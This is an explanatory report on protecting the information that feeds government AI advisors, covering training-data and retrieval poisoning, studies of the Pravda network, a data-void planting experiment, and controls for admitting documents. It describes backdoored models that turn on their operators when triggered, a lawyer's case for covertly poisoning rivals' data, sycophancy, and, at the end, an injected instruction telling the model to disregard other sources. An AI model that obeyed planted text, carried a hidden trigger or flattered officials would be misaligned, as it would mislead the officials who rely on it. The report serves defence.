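# Controlling and grading the information that reaches government AI advisors

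## How information reaches a government AI advisor

A government AI advisor is a language-model system that answers questions or drafts assessments for officials, together with the documents and tools that supply its information. Intelligence agencies and defence ministries began to announce such systems in 2023, and by 2026 one American platform had more than a million users. The advice depends on the text the system has taken in, so anyone who can change that text could change the advice, whether they are a foreign intelligence service, a careless contractor or an official who favours a particular theory. An agency that runs an advisor therefore needs to know every route by which text reaches it.

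### Training, retrieval and poisoning

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. It works in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which store whatever information the model has before anyone asks it a question.

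Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. In the process, the model learns grammar and many facts, along with whatever errors and slogans appeared often enough. In post-training, the developer uses examples, ratings and practice tasks to turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as intended. Neither stage leaves a record linking a sentence in an answer to a particular document, so an agency cannot look up where an idea in the weights came from or simply remove a bad source after training.

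Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. When a question arrives, software searches a set of documents, the collection, for matching passages and gives them to the model to answer from. In a common design, the software splits every document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and selects the passages with the closest lists. This measures relevance but doesn't check whether a passage is true, so a forged communiqué about a border clash will match a question about the clash as well as a genuine one does, and perhaps better if the forger wrote it with the question in mind. But a retrieved passage has a title and a date, and officials can inspect it and remove it from the collection.

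Poisoning means planting material in training data or in a collection to change what a model says or does. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, uses a similarly broad definition that covers training datasets, pretrained models and the repositories that systems draw on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* uses "data poisoning" only for training data and treats misleading inputs during operations, such as spoofed sensor readings, separately. It also describes models that behave normally in testing but turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears, a planted behaviour usually called a backdoor. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments, and some work suggests that backdoors can survive standard safety measures.

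An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and the internet. It stops live traffic in both directions, but it cannot undo anything that happened before the model was isolated, and it does not screen the documents that staff later carry across.

### One question, four routes

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry asks whether a neighbouring state is massing troops on the border and whether it intends to use them. The official pastes in a two-page note from a colleague at the embassy. The software combines the agency's standing instructions, the question and the note into one block of text. It then searches the collection and adds, say, five passages from newspapers and research institutes and three from the ministry's own cables. The model may also call a tool, perhaps a commercial satellite-image service or a live web search, and the software adds the result to the block.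 The model then calculates an answer from the block and its own weights, one token at a time.

Information reaches a government AI advisor through the model's weights, retrieved documents, the government's own reporting, and whatever the user types or the tools return.

The model's weights supply background knowledge. If no retrieved passage covers how earlier exercises on that border ended, the answer will still contain something about this, drawn from training. The weights also affect how the model combines the passages, including which explanation of the troop movements seems ordinary.

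An attacker can supply much of the text an advisor retrieves by planting only a few passages. If a hostile outlet places three passages in a collection of 40,000, they make up 0.0075% of it, and a spot check would almost certainly miss them. But if all three rank among the eight closest matches for the border question, they make up 37.5% of the retrieved passages. The attacker only needs to rank highly in one search, which is easiest in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists.

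The government's own reporting often passes through the same retrieval software, but it counts as a separate route because different people write it and different people can falsify it. An informant can invent a story, and a foreign service can stage a telephone call that it expects someone to overhear. Three cables that look independent may all go back to one attaché, a problem known as circular reporting.

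A leading question from the user makes sycophancy more likely. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy, a model's tendency to give operators the answers they want, among the ways such systems fail. The pasted note contains any mistakes the embassy colleague made. Tool results come from outside parties, and a web page can contain hidden text written as an instruction to the model.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a military example that combines several of these routes. Analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets. The system draws on intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual movement, and it returns a list with confidence levels and sourcing. An adversary could stage the conversations, park decoy vehicles or write the posts, all without breaking into a computer.

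| Route | Who could corrupt it | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who publishes on the web before the developer gathers training data; an insider at the developer or a data supplier | Questions to suppliers about training data; tests of the finished model |
| Retrieved documents | An approved publisher; an intruder on its website; a forger who gets a document into the collection | An allowlist (a list of the only sources the system may read); checks on admission; digital signatures |
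| The government's own reporting | An informant who invents; a foreign service that stages what it expects others to overhear; an insider | Grades for sources and for reports; provenance records that expose circular reporting |
| User input and tool results | A user with a leading question; the author of a pasted file; the operator of an outside service | Limits on tools; answers that show where each claim came from |

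### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to see it, and integrity means protecting it from falsification or alteration. A spy who copies the embassy's note breaches its confidentiality without changing a word. If someone changes "two battalions" to "two brigades", the note loses its integrity even if no outsider has read it. Some safeguards, such as access rights and audit logs, serve both purposes, but an agency can do very well at one and badly at the other.

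Government security rules developed mainly to protect confidentiality. The clearest example is the American classification system, which sorts sensitive information into confidential, secret and top secret according to how much harm a leak could do. Martin (2026) explains in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that information is secret if its unauthorised disclosure could seriously damage national security. These levels don't measure accuracy, so a fabricated report can be classified as highly as a sound one.

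Confidentiality rules also stop secrets from flowing down to unclassified systems but tend to leave unclassified text, including any planted material, fairly free to flow up to classified ones. For this reason, formal models of computer security treat protecting secrets and keeping out untrustworthy information as separate problems.

Rules for integrity are coming slowly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover systems that only advise a commander. They also note that a Pentagon team set up under the 2026 defence authorisation act is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

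### Deployments since 2023

In September 2023 the CIA's Open-Source Enterprise, the division that handles public and commercially available information, was preparing a ChatGPT-style tool for analysts. *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023) reported that it would serve all 18 US intelligence agencies but not policymakers or the public. Users would be able to see the original source of the information, an early integrity control that Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* describes as summaries with citations. The division's director, Randy Nixon, also expected the collection to keep growing with no limit except cost. That growth makes integrity harder to protect, because a larger open-source collection takes in more material from people with reasons to mislead.

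By May 2024 thousands of analysts were using the tool, now called Osiris. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said it was mainly used for summarising. Analysts still had to explain the data they cited and how they reached their conclusions. They also weighed incoming reports and the people who supplied them, and Mulchandani said the CIA didn't "have machines replicate any of that."

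The same month, Microsoft announced that it had placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. About 10,000 people could in theory use it once the agencies had tested and accredited it. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) describes the model as static, able to read files but not to learn from them or from the internet. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said this was for secrecy, so that the model would not learn from an agency's questions and later reveal them. Freezing the weights also helps integrity a little, since one user's bad document cannot alter the model for the next user. But OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4 before Microsoft isolated it, so the isolated model kept whatever it had learned from its training text.

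France's defence ministry opened its own AI platform, GenIAl.intradef, to all its civilian and military staff at the start of 2025 (Ministère des Armées, 2025), though RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) dates the launch to late 2024. The platform runs on cloud and computing capacity inside Intradef, the ministry's secure internal network, according to Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*. It offers translation, document synthesis and administrative help, and had passed 100,000 users by April 2026. The ministry favours models from the French company Mistral AI. The two signed a framework agreement that covers the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*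 adds that the contract runs for three years and allows installation on the ministry's own premises. Using a domestic supplier gives France more control over who handles the model weights, but does not by itself change the web text the models learn from.

The CIA had meanwhile moved beyond AI summaries. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in that report, but Ellis's words in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) don't go that far. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, while humans did the thinking. That division is harder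 to maintain than it was for Osiris, because whoever drafts a key judgment has already decided which reports matter.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026), so the official War Department release lists eight. According to the release, GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had 1.3 million users in its first five months. By July the figure was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

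Anthropic was not among the suppliers. It had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon rejected the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Using models from different developers can help control inputs because the models may not share the same planted falsehood, although they will have learned from much the same web. But each switch puts a different model behind a familiar interface, and test results for the old model do not carry over.

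Outsiders cannot easily tell how open GenAI.mil is to the fourth route, user input and tools. In its release, the department reported hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools. But an unnamed official told Vincent in September that users could not build agents there, connect other software to the platform or put it inside an inbox. The official was complaining about productivity, but each missing connection also means one fewer place for outside text to get in.

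### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as AI analysis comes to depend on large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They cite the American military's use of the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and the adoption of AI decision support in Russia, China and Israel.

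In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urged the United States to poison rivals' training data through covert action, partly because planting bad data costs much less than finding it. Conti argues that using an engineer on the inside would be the most effective method but also the riskiest. Small distortions that build up over time would be harder to detect than a single large one. Even a suspected attack is useful, because commanders who stop trusting their systems hesitate or go back to slower methods. Conti expects rivals to do the same in return and thinks the United States is especially exposed, since its military draws on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

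Most of Conti's examples concern image recognition, such as a drone that mistakes one army's vehicles for another's, so applying them to a language model that advises a minister is an inference. Conti also claims only that corrupted training data would make a mistake more likely, not certain.

Poisoned data aimed at a military system can also harm civilians, because militaries and civilians mix, share and reuse datasets. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* compares it with poisoned petrol in an armoured vehicle, which harms that vehicle and little else. Bad data meant for a targeting system can end up in a hospital's or an aid agency's software, and it is very hard to deal with once a model has learned from it.

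There is little public evidence that anyone has poisoned a government's AI advisor. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) asserts that adversaries are already poisoning the models that analysts and policymakers rely on, citing civilian research on hostile content in training data, but concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Conti cites no case in which planted data changed a government's decision. This lack of evidence should not reassure agencies much because, as INSS observes, users of a poisoned system may see only the resulting answer and never the original manipulation.

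## Choosing between a closed collection and live web search

Most public evidence about planted text comes from commercial chatbots that search the web, because outside researchers can test them but not a ministry's system. This evidence is relevant to an agency's first decision about retrieval, which is how much outside material its AI advisor may read.

### Four arrangements

The strictest arrangement is a closed collection, in which staff choose and load the documents and the advisor searches nothing else. An agency can instead let the advisor read live websites, but only those on an allowlist. Under open search with a blocklist, the advisor may read any site the agency has not blocked. An advisor can also answer from a closed collection by default and search the web only when a user asks it to.

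| Arrangement | What it keeps out | What it misses or lets through | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | Anything staff have not admitted, including a page that an attacker published this morning | Misses events since the last update, and languages or subjects that nobody collected | Staff time to select, load and withdraw documents; licences |
| Allowlist of live sites | Every page on an unlisted site | Misses small local outlets; lets through whatever appears on a listed site | Regular review of each site; paid access |
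| Open search with a blocklist | Known hostile sites | Misses few genuine sources; lets through new hostile sites and copies on other sites | A constant search for new hostile addresses |
| Closed collection, web on request | Web text in routine answers | Misses recent events until someone asks; lets through planted pages when someone does | The collection's upkeep, plus rules and logs for web requests |

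An allowlist is of little use if the listed sites block the agency's software. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State outlets from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey mostly allow it. If an agency listed 100 newspapers much like those in the survey and paid for none of them, its advisor could read about 29. Reviewing a list of 400 sites each quarter would also take 100 hours at 15 minutes per site, and longer if the reviewer has to find a translator.

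### Tests of the Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models.

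NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Its analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that 33.55% of the 450 responses repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses linked directly to Pravda articles containing the false claims.

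Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

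The 34 citations came from two sets of five questions. Questions based on claims from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations of Pravda in 160 answers, or about 9%. Questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 in 160 answers, or 12.5%. Three broad questions that journalists have covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else on a subject (a data void), and that the number of Pravda articles explains much less.

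The results also varied by product. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Gemini never cited the network, yet it gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. An agency that counted only Pravda links would have wrongly judged Copilot the least reliable.

Two later studies looked at a wider range of Russian sources. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 responses cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The 18% would include any response that cited RT in order to contradict it.

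In July 2026 Euronews reported on research by Demos, a British think tank, into the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, and is under US and EU sanctions. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine) tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of responses endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the foundation as a legitimate voice. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models gave 3,000 responses in total and cited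 the foundation's material through 437 different links. Many of those links led to other sites carrying the same material, so an official who counted them as independent reports would have been misled by circular reporting.

OpenAI told Euronews that the researchers had tested a model it had since retired and only ever offered to software developers. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. These replies are less reassuring for a government than for the public, because an agency that builds its own advisor may well start from a raw model.

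### Why the findings differ

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers worded their questions. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Donald Trump's social media app had never been available in Ukraine, and six of ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no. In the ISD study, which compared different wordings within a single design, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to biased ones and 24% of responses to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

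The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a note of caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. If a chatbot said that Ukrainian soldiers reportedly burned an effigy of Trump but that nobody had verified the video, only NewsGuard would count the answer as misinformation.

The measured error rate also depends on which claims are tested. NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 28% of responses in its June 2025 audit, which used claims from that month's news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for the next month, and NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) gives 35% for August. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within a summer. The longer trend is more informative. Between August 2024 and August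 2025, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. An agency can choose an advisor that says when it has no reliable information, even if consumers prefer one that always answers.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published, and developers could have blocked some Pravda sites by then. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that some chatbots had stopped citing the network by May.

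NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells ratings of news sources and, according to Sadeghi, one of its editors, a product called FAILSafe that supplies AI companies with data on false claims and the sites that spread them. Alyukov and colleagues criticise it for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme. They released their own materials and declared no competing interests, but their sample of 13 questions is small, and they could not rule out that some campaigns deliberately target data voids. Some groups are certainly trying to influence chatbots. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* relays a Bloomberg report that leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit described 200,000 German web pages made to manipulate AI sources.

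Neither 33% nor 5% is a good estimate of what would happen in a ministry. The data-void explanation is better supported, because people who disagree about the size of the problem accept it. Sadeghi also finds that chatbots handle heavily reported events well, such as the massacre in Bucha, and make mistakes when coverage is thin. This should worry governments more than the average error rate does, because officials often ask about subjects that few foreign journalists have written about, such as a particular brigade, a minor port or a deputy minister.

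A blocklist would have stopped only some of the false answers in these tests. NewsGuard concedes that new Pravda sites keep appearing as old ones are blocked. When some chatbots stopped citing Pravda in 2025, they repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites. ISD found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, which a block on RT's address would not catch. Blocking a site also does not remove Pravda articles that a model may have absorbed in training. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post critical of the Demos study, argues that the study's design cannot separate falsehoods the models retrieved from those they learned in training.

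### A planted page in each of 56 data voids

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested data voids by creating their own. They drafted 90 harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology and kept 56. For most of these, they had checked that ChatGPT found little or nothing on the subject when it searched the web.

They used five methods that earlier researchers had seen propagandists use on search engines:

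- attaching a false detail to a recent event, such as a rule that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red
- coining a new term, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones"
- giving an outdated term a new meaning
- renaming a familiar idea, so that two-factor authentication became "dual-proof login"
- supporting a conspiracy theory, such as one about governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside

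The researchers then published one web page for each void. ChatGPT wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long, and two of the researchers checked them. The pages were ordinary prose with no hidden instructions to the model, and they included invented names and figures that would be easy to recognise in an answer. Twenty pages went on a website address more than six years old with links from other sites. Another 21 went on new addresses that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new addresses they left for search engines to find.

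Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 responses. The whole study cost $1,080.

Planted material appeared in 156 responses, or 31%. The chatbot used the content and linked to the page in 144 of them, used the content without a link in five, and only listed the link in seven. Pages on the old address appeared in 56% of responses, pages on the new, submitted addresses in 29%, and the unsubmitted pages in none. The overall 31% therefore depends on how many pages of each kind the researchers chose to publish, and would be 42.3% without the unsubmitted pages.

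False details about recent events worked best of the five methods. Their odds of appearing (the chance that they appeared divided by the chance that they did not) were 3.57 times the average. The odds for conspiracy theories were only 0.29 times the average, possibly because loaded questions make chatbots more cautious. Adding statistics, citations and summaries to a page had no detectable effect. The user's tone and the choice of chatbot made no large difference overall, although Gemini was much more likely to pick up pages on the old address (78%) than on the new, submitted ones (14%).

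The researchers counted a success for the attacker whenever a chatbot used or cited the page's content, even if it added that no other source supported it. Of the 149 responses that did so, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or some expression of doubt. The other 109, which had none, make up about 22% of all the responses. That figure is a better guide to the danger than the 31% success rate, although some of the 109 may have attributed the claim to the page without vouching for it. Sceptical questions drew a warning 41% of the time, compared with 16% for neutral ones, so it is worth training officials to ask sceptically.

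The experiment does not show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked subjects with almost no competing information and their questions contained the planted terms or ideas. But they used only one page per subject, and a hostile service could publish several that appear to confirm one another.

A blocklist would probably have stopped none of the 56 pages, because nobody had a reason to list their addresses. An allowlist would have stopped all of them unless it included those addresses or GitHub, which hosted the new pages.

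The results also show a weakness in a closed collection that allows web searches on request. Users are most likely to request a search when the collection has nothing useful, often because few people have written about the subject. These are the subjects on which a single planted page can do the most damage. The software should therefore search the web only when a person asks, not automatically whenever the collection has no answer. The answer should separate web material from the rest and state how many separate origins that material has.

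### The case against closed collections

A collection that staff update every Friday contains nothing about a missile strike on Saturday. The advisor may report the gap or fill it with older information from its weights. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the false claim chatbots repeated most in NewsGuard's audit was that a flight proved China had sent a military plane to Iran. A closed collection would have shielded an official from that story, but if a colleague had already heard it and asked about it, the advisor would have had nothing to refute it with.

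Closed collections may also lack sources in some languages, because curators tend to collect what they can read. The open web has language problems too. Sadeghi reports that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in the other languages NewsGuard tested, and that other researchers found them especially prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, where there are fewer reliable texts to compete with it. But ISD found little variation between English and four other large European languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, reports substantial differences between regions. A closed collection in English avoids the risk of planted text, but it may leave an official dealing with a small country without any local text.

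Curators' opinions also shape a closed collection. Siskind's study for FDD put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to three chatbots and found that 57% of responses cited "state-aligned" media. FDD's own experts chose the outlets in that category. They left out the BBC, which they consider editorially independent, and included Al Jazeera because of its Qatari state funding, its links to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. Chatbots pointed to Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so the 57% figure depends heavily on that one judgement, and other experts would classify the channel differently. An agency that used FDD's list as a blocklist would also lose an outlet that chatbots cited for 70% of neutral questions about Gaza.

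Excluding hostile governments' sources altogether would be a mistake, because an official who asks about Moscow's position needs the Russian foreign ministry's statements. ISD counted a report from that ministry among its state-attributed sources. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies either block such sources or label them with their ownership and background. For a government AI advisor, labelling is usually better. A minister's office could also quietly drop research institutes that disagree with it. Written criteria and a log of every addition and removal make this harder to hide, especially if someone outside the policy team has to approve the changes.

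Even a well-chosen site can carry bad material. Wikipedia was the most-cited source in Siskind's study, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles. If the owner of an approved site lets its address lapse, a hostile buyer gets both its place on the allowlist and an established address, the kind that worked best for Guerra and colleagues. Official publications can also contain errors. Almost any government would put the EU's cybersecurity agency on its allowlist, but CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a report by the agency in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

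### A fast-moving crisis and a standing assessment

Suppose explosions hit a neighbouring country's main port at six in the morning and ministers meet at nine. The closed collection holds the port's layout and accident record but nothing about that morning's events. The best choice here is the closed collection plus an allowlist of sites that staff prepared beforehand. The list would contain the main news agencies, the port authority, the governments concerned and several local-language outlets. Staff would already have paid for access and checked that the software can open each site. One or two named analysts could search the open web, and the system would show their findings separately, as leads.

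Suppose officials ask the advisor 40 questions before the meeting, and ten concern details, such as the name of a damaged ship, for which the only web page is a hostile one on an established address. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, chatbots used or cited such pages in 53% of responses. Across all the pages tested, 73% of the responses that used or cited one carried no warning. At those rates, open search would bring planted content into about five of the ten answers, and about four of those five would carry no warning. These estimates are rough because the rates come from tests of consumer chatbots on invented subjects.

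With the allowlist, the planted content would reach none of the ten answers unless a listed site had repeated the story. The advisor should answer those questions by saying that it has no reporting. The disadvantage is in the other 30 questions, because if a dock worker posts the first genuine photograph on a personal page, only the analysts can find it. Staff will also want to add sites during the morning. Each addition should expire after, say, three days unless someone reviews it, so that the agency isn't left with an unchecked allowlist after the crisis.

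A fixed collection suits a yearly assessment of the same neighbour's naval shipbuilding, since little in the assessment depends on that day's news. The agency might gather 3,000 documents in three languages, including publications by the shipyards and the defence ministry, labelled as such, and date each version of the collection. If the advisor's estimate of submarine production changes between March and June, a reviewer can compare the two versions and see which documents are new, whereas a live website can change without anyone noticing.

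The analysts should still run the main questions on the open web once a quarter and compare the answers with those from the closed collection. If the web answer mentions a second shipyard that the collection lacks, they can look for the source of the claim and decide whether the evidence is good enough to admit. If everything about the shipyard goes back to one unfamiliar site, they should record the gap and leave the site out.

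## Admitting, updating and withdrawing documents

If the analysts find a sound source for that second shipyard, someone has to load it into the collection, and the advisor may then quote it to anyone who asks. The document will need attention for as long as it stays there, because its publisher may correct it, it may become outdated, or it may turn out to be a forgery.

*AI Data Security* (2025) is a reasonable baseline for handling data. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wrote it with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts. Its intended readers include owners of national security systems, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The agencies advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path data takes through a system. The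 log should be a signed database in which people can add entries but not alter old ones, so that nobody can change the data unnoticed.

Most of the guidance is about training data, and it does not discuss retrieval. Some of its advice would do harm if applied to a document collection. It suggests using software to remove statistically unusual items, but in an intelligence collection the unusual item may be the only true report of an unexpected event. For data gathered from the web, it suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, but an item published across the Pravda network's 150 sites would pass that test. It also recommends adding good data to outnumber the bad, but notes that this works only during training.

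### From arrival to admission

Suppose a foreign research institute emails the agency a 60-page report on the shipyard. A staff member first confirms that the institute sent it, perhaps by downloading the same report from the institute's website or calling a number the agency already had. This is quicker if the institute signed the report digitally. These checks establish who sent the report, but not whether it is accurate.

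Software then computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that a fixed mathematical procedure derives from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common procedure, gives 64 characters for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "two submarines" to "ten submarines" gives a completely different one. If a hash computed in June matches the one recorded in March, staff can be confident that nobody has changed the file. They should keep the list of hashes on a separate system, because an intruder with access to both could replace the file and its hash together.

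The agency should store web documents themselves, not just links to them. The NSA and its partners warn about datasets that consist of links, because anyone who buys a lapsed web address can change what the link leads to. An attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. They also cite an analysis of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times. Attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of the text by editing pages just before they were copied. An agency that loads Wikipedia could wait two weeks and leave out any edits that volunteers have since reversed.

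Staff next fill in a record for the document.

| Field | Entry for the shipyard report | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | 4417, version 1 | Tells later versions apart |
| Origin | The institute, the two authors and their funder | Lets users judge the source |
| Dates | Published March 2026; satellite images from 2024 | Shows how old the information is |
| Hash | 64 characters | Reveals any change to the file |
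| Sender check | Name of the officer; the method used | Shows who vouched for the document |
| Related items | Two newspaper summaries | Links copies to one origin |
| Review | Expires March 2027 | Forces someone to look again |
| Status | Admitted, held or withdrawn | Controls whether the advisor can retrieve it |

If the record gave only the publication date, the advisor could present the 2024 images as showing the state of the shipyard in 2026.

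If something about a document looks wrong, it should go into a separate store that the advisor cannot search. The guidance says organisations should not store suspicious data at all. That makes sense for training, but an intelligence agency may want to keep a forgery as evidence of what someone wants its ministers to believe.

Holding documents back for review takes staff time, most of it spent on false alarms. Suppose 500 documents arrive each working day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and the screening software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 20 days, reviewers will see about 100 false alarms and at most one hostile document. At ten minutes each, the reviews take only about 17 hours, but reviewers who have cleared 100 documents in a row may well clear a hostile one too. A supervisor can test them by occasionally adding a harmless document made to look hostile.

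When the institute corrects its report, staff should add the new version as a separate entry, signed by whoever made the change, as the guidance recommends. They also have to remove the old version from the search index. Otherwise the advisor may retrieve both versions, and the uncorrected one may be the closer match.

### Finding near-duplicates

The report may already be in the collection under another title, or a newspaper may have reprinted most of it. Comparing hashes does not detect these copies, because changing one comma produces a different hash. The NSA and its partners name several ways to find near-duplicates, including fuzzy matching and clustering, but give no measurements of how well they work.

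One common method compares short runs of words. Software lists every run of five consecutive words in each document, then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of different runs in the two combined. A 300-word news story has 296 runs. If a copy changes one word in the middle, five runs change, so the two versions share 291 of 301 runs and score 0.97. If another website adds a 50-word introduction, its version has 346 runs, including all 296 of the original runs, and scores 0.86. Two reporters' separate stories about the same press conference would usually score far lower.

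This method misses translations, which share almost no runs of text with the original, and thorough paraphrases. To find those, the agency can compare the lists of numbers that retrieval software computes for each passage, provided the software handles both languages. But two independent reports of the same explosion will also have similar lists, so a person has to decide whether one report was copied from the other.

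Developers often delete near-duplicates before training a model. Doing this in a collection would be a mistake, because a small difference may be the most important thing about a document. For example, a forged communiqué might differ from the genuine one only in changing "two battalions" to "two brigades". The software should show reviewers which words differ. If the copies are harmless, staff can link them to one origin and let only one appear among the passages retrieved for any question, so that they do not look like separate confirmations.

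### Text that a model mistakes for an instruction

A document may also contain text meant for the model rather than for human readers. The model receives the agency's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and the markers that separate these parts are also tokens. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions from the agency and the user and to treat documents as information, but this learned tendency can fail. If a retrieved report contains a sentence telling AI systems to disregard all other sources, the model may follow it as though an official had typed it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

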